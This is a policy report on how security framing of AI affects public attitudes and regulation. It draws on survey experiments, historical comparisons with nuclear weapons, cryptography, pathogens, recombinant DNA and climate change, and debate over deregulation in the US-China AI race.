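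Some legislators have rejected warnings of extinction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The fairest reading of the evidence is probably in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how humanlike descriptions of AI can mislead. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's finding as evidence that such warnings do not simply distract individuals, but considers their effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention an open question.

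### What state legislators responded to

Few experiments have involved lawmakers. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who run an AI governance lab at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes six versions of the email. There were three types: a story, expert information, and a control that only gave the think tank's background. Each type had one form emphasizing technological competition and another emphasizing ethics. The competition story was about growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

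Schiff and Schiff then counted who clicked on a link and who registered for or attended a webinar on AI. They didn't measure votes, bills or opinions. Stories increased engagement by 34% compared with the control email, and expert information increased it by 28%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 10 of every 100 offices had responded to the control email, 13 or 14 would have responded to the stories.

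Legislators engaged with the emails about ethics as much as with the ones about competition, which is the comparison that matters most for security framing. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that this held regardless of party. If rivalry with China were especially persuasive to politicians, the competition emails should have drawn more engagement. However, a click shows interest rather than agreement, and some of the clicks may have come from staff. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT, when few state legislators had any reason to see AI as a security problem. Schiff and Schiff found more engagement in professionalized legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy, so the same emails might draw less engagement now that many more legislators have dealt with the subject.

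### How many people change their answer

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) report an experiment within a nationally representative online survey. Among respondents who read no framing text, 58% supported developing AI, compared with 55% of those who read a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity." The 3-point difference is a net figure, since the sentence may have made a few people more supportive. Detecting a difference this small requires a large sample, because even with 500 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 6 points.

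Longer texts seem to have a larger effect. In May 2024, 877 Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's risks, including lost jobs, surveillance and harm to education. They rated federal regulation 0.21 points more important on a seven-point scale than 1,330 people who read only a definition of AI. If nobody moved down, that difference could come from 21 in 100 readers moving up one point each, or 7 in 100 moving up three. Some of those readers would only have gone from thinking regulation important to thinking it very important, so probably far fewer than 21 in 100 changed sides.

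The same article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points, about three times its effect on support for regulation. One likely reason is that most people already wanted regulation, which left less room for an increase. A matching article on AI's benefits raised support for development but had no clear effect on support for regulation. Both articles covered several subjects, so the experiment can't show which dangers worried people.

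### Catastrophe, arms races and other frames

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in humanlike terms changes people's views when the content stays the same. The experiment ran between January and May 2026 with 815 American participants, most of whom read neutral articles about AI, either with humanlike terms or with those terms edited out. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think," while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them." The wording made little or no difference to people's views on loss of control, safety testing or AI's effect on society.

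Another 97 participants read articles about severe dangers, including one that said AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The articles had a substantial effect on their views. Hou and colleagues didn't ask about support for any policy, and they tested humanlike language, not security language. Still, their results suggest that a text's claims about AI matter more than its vocabulary. If that also holds for security language, only replacing "risk" with "threat" in a speech might have very little effect.

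Messages about extinction also seem less effective at getting people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who mostly work for advocacy and policy groups, tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Risks to jobs and children did best, and existential risk did worst, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization*. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post, reports a similar result from a randomized trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. These tests measured how well messages mobilize people, which is different from how much people support restrictions. Someone who thinks extinction is plausible and wants strict rules might still be more likely to write to a legislator about their child's chatbot.

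Framing can also lower support for regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which messages about AI's environmental benefits reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies for adopting AI.

The best-known test of arms-race language dates from 2019, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 people for a report on American attitudes to AI. According to *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of that GovAI report, every respondent first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read a short news article. One article quoted a National Security Council official and said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk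 of a catastrophic war. A third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. It is unclear from the chapter's text whether this is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. If 50 of every 100 people would have agreed without the article, a relative fall means that about 13 or 14 fewer would agree after reading it, and a fall in percentage points means that 27 fewer would.

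The article about staying ahead of China had little effect, but even the control group had read about an arms race, so the experiment couldn't measure how national-security framing affects people who haven't already encountered it. The articles also quoted different people, including Musk, so the result may partly reflect what readers thought of him in the 2010s. Zhang and Dafoe's more lasting finding may be that many people don't see racing and cooperating as alternatives. Of those who wanted cooperation with China, 29% also wanted more military investment.

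No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared national-security, catastrophic, economic and ordinary-safety frames on the same policy question. The closest substitute is a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. *The AI Safety Majority*, the institute's report on the poll, found that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight differently worded questions and was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models. The questions described different policies as well as different reasons for them, so this result doesn't prove that security language reduces support.

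The poll is more informative about the alternatives that people have in mind. According to AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), voters answered as follows when they had to choose between two policies:

| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
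| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Twenty-one percent of voters chose the ban over mandatory standards, while 63 percent chose it over no regulation. None of the framing texts produced a difference nearly as large. A politician who wants support for a harsh measure might therefore do better to persuade voters that the only alternative is to do nothing than to frighten them further.

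### Why a change in attitudes may not reach policy

People in an experiment usually read only one side of an argument, while voters hear several. In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland asked 1,202 adults about government tests for AI programs that make decisions with large effects on people's lives. Between 59% and 69% found each argument against such tests convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. Yet the public remained warier of unconstrained AI than of government regulation, so a message can persuade people without changing which policy they prefer.

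Polls on competition with China also give different results depending on whether the question includes a trade-off. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of Americans rated the importance of their country's leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, but the question included no trade-off. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when voters were given one in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Someone could therefore argue that the public wants a race by quoting only the RAND figure, or a slowdown by quoting only the April poll.

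The effects may also fade. Hou and colleagues measured opinions in the same session as the reading, and a shift of a fraction of a point could well be gone a week later, once people have read other things. But they also point out that small effects might build up when people meet the same language repeatedly. A single session can't show which of these happens.

Officials also differ from survey respondents. President Trump has said the country is in a race for global dominance in AI, but *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll in which voters cared more about guardrails than about leading China. A coalition of artists' groups that wants limits on AI paid for the poll, so it deserves some caution. An official may listen mainly to voters in his own party, and Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered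 it important for the United States to lead in AI. Officials who use existing powers, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, may not need the public's agreement.

Even when fear spreads, it may not produce support for restrictions. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that people who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of military AI, contrary to the researchers' expectations. They suggest that some respondents may reason, as states do in an arms race, that their country can't let only its rivals have a dangerous technology. Another possible explanation is that these respondents just think AI is important. The survey recorded opinions without changing them, so it can't show that fear caused the support.

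### Secrecy and restricted access

The experiments have measured fear of AI, support for regulating and developing AI, and views on military spending and cooperation with China. They haven't measured whether a security frame makes people willing to let officials classify test results, decide which companies may use a model, or act without a vote in the legislature. Support for regulation is a poor measure of that willingness, because someone who wants AI companies to publish their safety tests and someone who wants the government to keep those tests secret could both say they favor more regulation.

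An experiment on this wouldn't be difficult to run. Researchers could describe the same AI model, such as one that finds flaws in banking software, to every participant. They could tell some participants that China is trying to steal it, others that its developers can't fully control it, and the rest only that it needs testing like any other product. Then they could ask who should be allowed to use the model, whether the public should see the test results, and who should make these decisions. The answers would show whether security framing increases support for secrecy and control when the danger is the same.

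## What happened when earlier technologies were treated as security threats?

No experiment has tested how governments respond to security framing, but their responses to earlier dangers can be compared. Nuclear weapons, cryptography, pathogens, recombinant DNA and climate change all prompted warnings of disaster, and governments' responses ranged from severe restrictions to almost none. A useful comparison covers who raised the alarm and in what terms, who held the technology, what governments restricted, and how much of that restriction they later dropped. It also covers whether the technology depended on a chokepoint, meaning something physical and scarce that a government could control.

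### Nuclear weapons

The US Army built the atomic bomb in secret during the Second World War, so the government already had it when Congress first debated how to control it. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress put the common defense and security above every other aim, including public welfare and free competition. It also moved control from the Army to a five-member civilian commission, but according to *Security Classification of Information*, a study of American secrecy rules, it kept the Army's rigid controls on information.

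The secrecy was unusually broad. The 1954 version of the law, reproduced in the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982), defines Restricted Data as all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material for them, and on using that material to generate energy, unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret as soon as someone thinks of it, without an official having to classify it first. The rule covers even a bomb design by a physicist who works alone and has never seen a government file.

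The drafting of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 provides some of the best evidence that having an enemy leads governments to restrict a technology more tightly. Senator Brien McMahon's bill, introduced in December 1945, included a section on the "dissemination" of information. In February 1946, news broke that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had sought atomic secrets. Congress then tightened the section and renamed it "control of information." The bomb had not become more destructive in the meantime, so a change in the technology can't explain the extra secrecy. But the spies were real, so the episode is better evidence for the effect of an enemy than for the effect of rhetoric.

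That summer American diplomats also presented the bomb as a danger to everyone. On June 14 Bernard Baruch told a new United Nations commission that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead." He proposed an international authority that would manage dangerous nuclear work everywhere and inspect for cheating. No country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Soviet diplomats wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up their veto, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed. By then the United States had passed its own national law, the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on August 1.

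The US Congress later relaxed parts of the system. *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed the government to share some restricted data with other countries. In 1954 Congress let private companies own nuclear reactors, and in 1958 the United States resumed weapons cooperation with Britain, a wartime partner that the 1946 Act had shut out.

Controls on materials have held up better than controls on ideas. Under the 1951 law, nobody could possess or transfer fissionable material, such as the uranium or plutonium used in a bomb, without the commission's permission. Tucker (2007), in *Strategies to Prevent Bioterrorism*, points out that producing enough of this material takes a large industrial base and most likely the resources of a state. So governments can watch a fairly small number of facilities.

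Information was harder to contain. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* that described how a hydrogen bomb works. He had pieced the design together from public sources, but the Department of Energy argued that it was still secret. Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly stopping the article would infringe free speech, while wrongly allowing it could help bring about nuclear annihilation. Leicht expects intelligence officials to weigh errors in the same lopsided way when they judge AI models. About six months later other people published similar material, the government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article. No higher court ever ruled on whether the government can constitutionally treat such information as secret when it comes from public sources.

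### Cryptography

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the twentieth century, armies and intelligence agencies did most of the important work on encryption, and the US government listed encryption products as munitions, along with tanks and missiles. Officials warned that foreign governments, and later terrorists and drug traffickers, would use strong encryption to keep American eavesdroppers from reading their messages. But by the late 1970s university researchers were publishing major advances, and by the 1990s software companies wanted to sell encryption to ordinary customers.

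The main restriction was on exports. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily get permission to sell encryption software abroad only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. Each extra bit doubles that number, so trying every 128-bit key would take about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long. In 1995 a French researcher with access to roughly 120 computers broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days. American companies were therefore selling foreign customers encryption that one researcher could break, while some of their competitors abroad could sell stronger encryption.

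Governments had no single point at which they could stop the spread of cryptography, because anyone could copy the code. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which people could legally take out of the country and scan back into a computer.

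Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program. He argued that source code is speech, so requiring a license to publish it was censorship. A district judge agreed, and so did a federal appeals panel in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case. President Clinton had moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and under the Commerce Department's control in 1996. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government changed its rules to let companies export most retail encryption products with keys of any length after a one-time review.

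The government probably relaxed its rules on strong encryption because foreign alternatives existed, the software industry was losing sales, online commerce needed good encryption, and the courts might have struck the rules down. A change of frame doesn't explain the decision, since security officials were still calling strong encryption dangerous. The litigation probably mattered less than its fame suggests, because it never produced a final ruling against the government.

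### Pathogens

American controls on pathogens began after Larry Wayne Harris, who had microbiology training and ties to white supremacists, used a false letterhead to buy three vials of plague bacteria by mail in 1995. No law stopped private citizens from buying them, so prosecutors could convict him only of fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by ordering health officials to list "select agents," pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health (Morse, *Pathogen Security*, 2015). Laboratories had to register if they shipped or received a listed agent, but not if they only kept one. Morse cochaired the committee that designed this framework, so he isn't a neutral judge of it.

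US rules on biological agents became much stricter after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in the autumn of 2001, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. Congress made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent without a peaceful justification. It also barred certain categories of people from handling select agents, including most citizens of countries that the State Department calls sponsors of terrorism. From 2002 Congress required laboratories that held a select agent to register, with limited exemptions, and scientists to give fingerprints and pass an FBI background check.

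These laws affected more people than experts had expected. The Scientist's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reports that some had predicted 200 to 250 labs would have to comply, but a government count found listed agents at 1,653 laboratories. One student at the University of Connecticut, Tomas Foral, kept some anthrax-infected tissue when his professor told him to clear out a freezer. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reports that federal prosecutors charged him with unjustified possession. Other researchers gave up their samples, including microbiologists at Stanford who, according to Tucker, decided that the paperwork and security weren't worth it.

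In the best attempt to measure the effect on research, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, counted published papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws. For comparison, they also counted papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the laws don't cover. Morse gives their figures for the number of research papers per million dollars of funding:

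| Organism | Under the rules? | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

*Klebsiella* research also became more expensive, so the rules can't explain the whole change. If anthrax research had lost productivity at the same rate as *Klebsiella* research, it would have fallen to about 11 papers per million dollars instead of 3. After adjusting for the *Klebsiella* trend, the cost per paper rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

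Even these smaller figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Morse notes that Dias and colleagues did not account for the type of research, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the cost of animal studies in high-containment laboratories. Funding also rose sharply after 2001, and scientists who suddenly receive much more money may well produce fewer papers per dollar. Tucker reports that many newcomers to the field had little experience with dangerous pathogens.

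Researchers had plenty of complaints, mostly about how the rules worked. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, an Army virologist told Grant that getting clearance for her top-containment laboratory took about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff needed six to nine months just to get into the lower-containment laboratory where they trained. But in a survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators thought the government should regulate these agents.

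Research on the listed agents also grew in absolute terms, with more papers, more scientists and more institutions involved. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) counted five American laboratories able to handle the most dangerous pathogens before the 2001 attacks, and 15 or more in operation or development by 2009. Security fears led Congress both to restrict access to pathogens and to pay for more people to work with them.

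By the end of 2012, the government had approved more than 13,000 people to work with select agents, the dangerous pathogens and toxins covered by the rules. Giving so many people access may have undermined the purpose of the rules, because investigators concluded that the anthrax used in the 2001 attacks had probably come from a federal laboratory. But laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and accidental releases between 2004 and 2010, and none involved a theft. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the rules prevented thefts, because nobody collected the same reports before the rules existed.

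The government later relaxed some of the requirements. From 2003 officials exempted weakened strains, such as those used in vaccines, and in 2010 President Obama ordered them to separate the most dangerous agents from the rest and set special security standards for that group. The core of the system remains in force. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes one gap in its current controls on synthetic DNA, which cover whole virus genomes but not shorter dangerous sequences.

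### Different frames for the same pathogens

Tucker compared the American response to bioterrorism with Germany's. American officials treated it as a security problem, while German officials mostly treated it as part of the larger problem of infectious disease. Germany had no anthrax attack, only hoaxes, and it passed no new biosecurity law after 2001. The comparison seems at first to support the claim that security framing leads to restriction.

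But German scientists faced restrictions too. Germany has required licenses for work with dangerous pathogens since 1900, and its rules cover more organisms than the American list. After 2001 it also introduced reliability checks for some of these scientists under an existing law, using much the same process as for access to classified information. The two countries differ most clearly in whom they exclude, since the United States bars people partly by nationality and Germany generally doesn't, although some of its sensitive facilities are closed to noncitizens. The security framing seems to have affected whom the restrictions targeted more than how strict they were overall.

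British policy suggests that an attack on an ally and the threat of terrorism at home can be enough to make a country tighten its rules on dangerous pathogens, even without an anthrax attack of its own. Morse recounts that Parliament passed an antiterrorism act in 2001 that increased controls on these pathogens and provided for vetting laboratory staff.

Security concerns about bird flu research led to a request for secrecy that didn't last. By 2011 two research teams had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a rough model for human infection. According to Deutscher Ethikrat, Germany's national ethics council, an American advisory board at first recommended leaving important methods and data out of the published papers. The board had no power to forbid publication. Many scientists objected, and officials couldn't find a workable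 way to give the details only to people who needed them. The board reversed its position in March 2012 after reviewing revised manuscripts, and both papers came out that year.

The Dutch government required one of the teams to get an export license before submitting its final manuscript to an American journal. It granted the license, but the episode showed that officials could apply existing weapons-related trade law to a scientific paper.

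Kelle and Dando (2026), in *Gain-of-function virology as dual-use research of concern*, trace how American officials have treated this research over about 25 years. For most of that time, the framing was risk-based, and scientists used their authority to keep oversight largely in their own hands. After the dispute over whether COVID-19 had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, the framing became threat-based. The president and Congress became involved, and the rules became stricter and legally enforceable.

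This case comes closer than most to showing the effect of a frame, because the type of research stayed much the same. But the pandemic had killed millions of people, and the suspected laboratory was in China. The evidence of danger, the frame and the presence of a rival all changed together, so the history can't show which one caused the stricter rules.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1974 a group of prominent biologists, including scientists who had first joined DNA from different organisms, called for a pause on some experiments of this kind because they feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. Researchers met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume safely. The following year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that set levels of laboratory containment according to the danger of an experiment and prohibited some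 experiments altogether.

The government had no physical chokepoint, but it controlled the grants. Institutions that took NIH money for this research had to follow the guidelines, but companies could choose whether to comply. Members of Congress proposed stricter laws in the late 1970s, but none passed. As scientists gained experience and the feared accidents didn't happen, NIH relaxed many of the limits. Morse credits the scientists' early action with avoiding restrictive legislation. In this case, people feared a catastrophe and the government responded with fairly ordinary regulation.

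However, the scientists at Asilomar reached this outcome by limiting the problem to accidents, which, unlike deliberate attacks, researchers could prevent with better laboratories. Kelle and Dando write that the leading participants acknowledged in principle that others might misuse the technology, but decided not to deal with biological weapons. Around that time, the Soviet Union was secretly starting a large biological weapons program that would use genetic engineering. Asilomar is therefore a better model for preventing accidents than for preventing deliberate attacks. It is also unclear whether the response would have stayed mild if the public had known about the Soviet program.

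### Climate change

Climate change, though not a technology, also tests the theory, because people have described it as a security threat for years and few exceptional measures have followed. Britain brought climate change to the United Nations Security Council in 2007, and American military advisers have called it a "threat multiplier" that makes other conflicts worse. In 2021 Russia vetoed a council resolution that would have made climate a regular part of its work on conflict. Most climate policy still takes the form of taxes, subsidies, technical standards and negotiated targets.

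In a 2016 book, Thomas Diez, Franziskus von Lucke and Zehra Wellmann changed the theory to account for this. As Kelle and Dando summarize their position, risk-based framing is a weaker kind of securitization. This distinction helps explain why climate warnings led to planning and precaution but rarely to emergency powers. It also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any response could count as the result of one kind or the other.

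The number of people a restriction affects may be an equally good explanation. Nearly everyone uses fossil fuels, so a government that rationed them as strictly as plutonium would anger most of its voters. By contrast, only about 410 American facilities were registered under the select-agent rules in October 2006.

### Rivalry and threats to all humanity

Nathan Sears, whose idea of existential security came up earlier, wrote his doctoral dissertation on why states fail to act against threats to all of humanity. *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the abstract. Sears studied international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He found that, without a world government, the response to a warning depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or compete.

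On his account, leaders hear two competing stories, one about protecting humanity and another about protecting the nation. Three conditions affect which one prevails:

- how stable the distribution of power between states is
- how much influence the domestic groups promoting each story have, and what those groups want
- what political leaders themselves believe about the threat

When these conditions favor the national story, leaders fear the rival more than they fear the danger they share with it.

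The failure of the Baruch Plan fits this account well. The Biological Weapons Convention is harder to interpret. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban a whole class of weapons while their Cold War relations were improving, which also fits. But President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers doubted their military value, so the United States gave up little by signing the treaty. Great powers may agree most easily to give up what they don't much want. The treaty also had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union went on to violate it on a huge scale.

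The theory also risks the same circularity as other research on securitization if researchers treat an agreement as evidence of the consensus that supposedly produced it. They would need to measure rivalry separately, for example through military spending or diplomatic crises in the years before the talks.

Other scholars explain the failures differently. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, agree that every attempt to securitize nuclear weapons and climate change on behalf of humanity has failed so far, but focus on how talk of an existential threat treats humanity's time as finite. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that nuclear states resist disarmament partly because their nuclear routines help give them the stable identity they need. This could explain why disarmament stayed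 incomplete in the 1990s, when rivalry between Washington and Moscow was unusually low.

Sears's finding still matters for AI because governments can fail to protect humanity and still restrict a technology. In 1946, rivalry between countries helped defeat international control and strengthened secrecy at home. Similarly, people who warn that AI endangers everyone might get considerable national control but very little international cooperation.

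### Frame, chokepoint or enemy

The five cases compare as follows:

| Case | Who raised the alarm, and how | Who held it | Physical chokepoint | What governments restricted | What they later relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Scientists and officials, as a danger to the nation and to humanity | The state | Strong (fissionable material) | Information, materials and facilities | Some sharing with allies and private use; most controls remain |
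| Cryptography | Intelligence and police officials, as a tool for adversaries and criminals | The state, then also companies and universities | None | Exports | Most export limits by 2000 |
| Pathogens after 2001 | Congress and security officials, as a terrorist weapon | Public and private laboratories | Partial (samples, though many agents occur in nature) | Possession, transfer and who may do the work | Rules on weakened strains; the core remains |
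| Recombinant DNA | The researchers, as a possible accident | Mostly universities | None, though the government controlled grants | Some experiments, through funding guidelines | Many of the limits |
| Climate change | Scientists, diplomats and military advisers, as a shared danger | Nearly everyone | Weak (many fuel sources and users) | Little by exceptional measures | Little to relax |

The presence of an enemy best fits the pattern of restrictions. Governments imposed strong security restrictions in the three cases where officials could name an enemy, and milder or more ordinary rules in the other two. Threat-based framing fits equally well, but only because its definition includes naming an enemy. Exceptional measures seem much less likely when speakers call something a threat to survival without naming an enemy, as many have with climate change.

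The presence of a chokepoint better predicts whether a restriction will last than whether a government will try to impose one. The government restricted cryptography even though it had no chokepoint, but most of those controls didn't survive, while the nuclear controls on materials did. Pathogens are a partial exception. The rules on them have lasted for more than twenty years, even though Morse notes that someone with microbiological training can isolate many select agents from nature. The number and wealth of the people the rules burden may explain this, since a few hundred laboratories have much less political influence than the software industry had in the 1990s.

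AI resembles several of these cases. The scarce chips used to train frontier models are a chokepoint, which is one reason governments put export controls on them. But people can copy an open-weight model as easily as they copied PGP. Private companies also hold most of the technology, as they did with commercial encryption. If the historical pattern holds, governments will find it easier to restrict who can train the most capable models than to recall those already in circulation.

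That pattern could easily be a coincidence, though. An irrelevant factor present in three of the five cases, chosen at random, would have a one in ten chance of matching the three heavily restricted ones. With three such factors, each independent of the others, the chance that at least one would match is about 27%. Most of the judgments in the table are also matters of degree, so a different author could fill in some cells differently and find that another factor fits best.

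The cases aren't independent. Officials who regulated one technology had often learned from an earlier one, and the anthrax letters came weeks after the attacks of September 11. The cases also aren't a random sample, because historians remember technologies that caused a public fight, and few people write about restrictions that were never imposed.

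## Can security framing loosen rules on AI instead of tightening them?

In the historical cases, governments that could name an enemy usually tightened their rules, but an enemy can also be a reason to relax them. If the United States is racing China to build the most powerful AI, any rule that slows American companies can seem to help China. According to this rival thesis, national-security framing leads governments to cut foreigners' access to chips and models while freeing domestic developers from safety tests, reporting duties and state laws. If so, the expectation that security talk brings more control would hold only for exports.

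### The Regulation Sacrifice

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025), makes the fullest case that security framing can loosen rules on AI. It describes a "Regulation Sacrifice," a bargain in which governments give up safety oversight to win the AI race and plan to write the rules later, from a position of strength. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." Abiri thinks that when politicians equate leadership in AI with national security, a policy choice with several reasonable answers becomes a question of survival, and leniency looks like the only patriotic option. This is a form of securitization in which the exceptional measure is, unusually, the removal of ordinary rules.

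Abiri argues that the bargain makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

- A burst of unregulated speed produces a lead that rivals can't quickly erase.
- Safety rules slow developers enough to matter in the race.
- Reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

He has the most data on the first assumption. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare AI models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in about a year. But some of this narrowing would have happened anyway, because two models that both approach a perfect score can't be far apart.

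Whether the second assumption holds depends on what kind of delay a rule causes. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and a testing requirement holds back every release by one month. If research continues during the tests, the lead in released models falls to five months and stays there. But if the requirement made research 10% slower, the lead would shrink every year. Politicians who call regulation a handicap rarely say which kind of delay they mean.

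On the third assumption, Abiri argues that deregulation would leave countries more exposed to cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda in the near term, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AI systems that nobody can control. These arguments against deregulation could all be correct even if security framing caused none of it. Abiri also says the idea persists because it serves companies that want less oversight and politicians who want simple stories. If so, commercial interest may have produced both the security language and the deregulation.

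### What the companies asked for

Abiri's main evidence about the industry comes from letters that AI companies sent to the White House in March 2025, after the White House asked for advice on a planned AI Action Plan. Mintz (2025) reports that the government received 8,755 comments. Abiri quotes only a few of them, all from some of the largest companies. He concludes that the industry had thoroughly adopted national-security framing and was using it to seek relief from regulation.

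OpenAI's letter used security framing to argue for looser rules. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030." He argued that state AI laws help China because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. He proposed that companies work voluntarily with the federal government and, in return, get relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. He argued similarly about copyright, saying Chinese developers would train on the same material regardless of the law.

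Anthropic used the same frame to ask for more restriction. In its letter, Anthropic (2025) endorsed the goal of American "dominance" in AI, then recommended tighter export controls, including on the H20, a chip Nvidia had introduced for the Chinese market. It also wanted more money for enforcement and controls on exporting some model weights. It thought the government should require developers, including Anthropic, to test AI systems for critical national-security risks if evidence showed that the systems posed them.

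Abiri's reading of this letter is partly wrong. He cites Anthropic's request that the government remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment" as an example of a company seeking regulatory relief. But the sentence continues "at the federal agencies," and it comes from a section about getting the government to buy and use AI faster. Anthropic did want quicker permits for power plants and data centers, which is a form of deregulation, but it doesn't loosen rules on AI safety.

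Other submissions show the same variety. Google wanted the government to develop protocols with industry for the national-security risks of frontier AI, and Abiri quotes its request that federal law override state laws on frontier models. American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* reports that Google also wanted export controls that would keep American businesses competitive. The AI Alliance asked the government not to put any export controls on open models. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, found that the biggest companies also disagreed about how to thwart China. Since such different requests came with the same security framing, the framing alone can't explain what a company asked for. The company's business probably explains more. For example, an AI developer loses little when Chinese competitors can't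 buy chips, while a chip maker loses customers.

The dates also make it hard to argue that the letters caused the change in policy. President Trump had already repealed Biden's AI order in January, and Lehane opened his letter by quoting Trump's replacement order and Vice President Vance's February speech in Paris. Companies asking a new administration for favors naturally use its language. The letters could still have influenced the Action Plan in July, but officials didn't do everything OpenAI wanted. Lehane had asked them to keep a modified version of Biden's three-tier system for exporting chips, and the Commerce Department scrapped the system two months later.

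A failed attempt in Congress is better evidence. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the arms race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Rivalry with China evidently did not persuade legislators who wanted their states to keep their own laws. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, pursuing part of the same aim without Congress. Loosening rules on security grounds, like imposing restrictions, seems easier when only the executive has to agree.

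### The American record from 2022 to 2025

Officials gave different reasons for different measures, and the measures affected different people.

| Date | Measure | Main frame officials used | Who was restricted | Who was freed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Export controls on advanced chips | Security | Chinese buyers and American chip sellers | Nobody |
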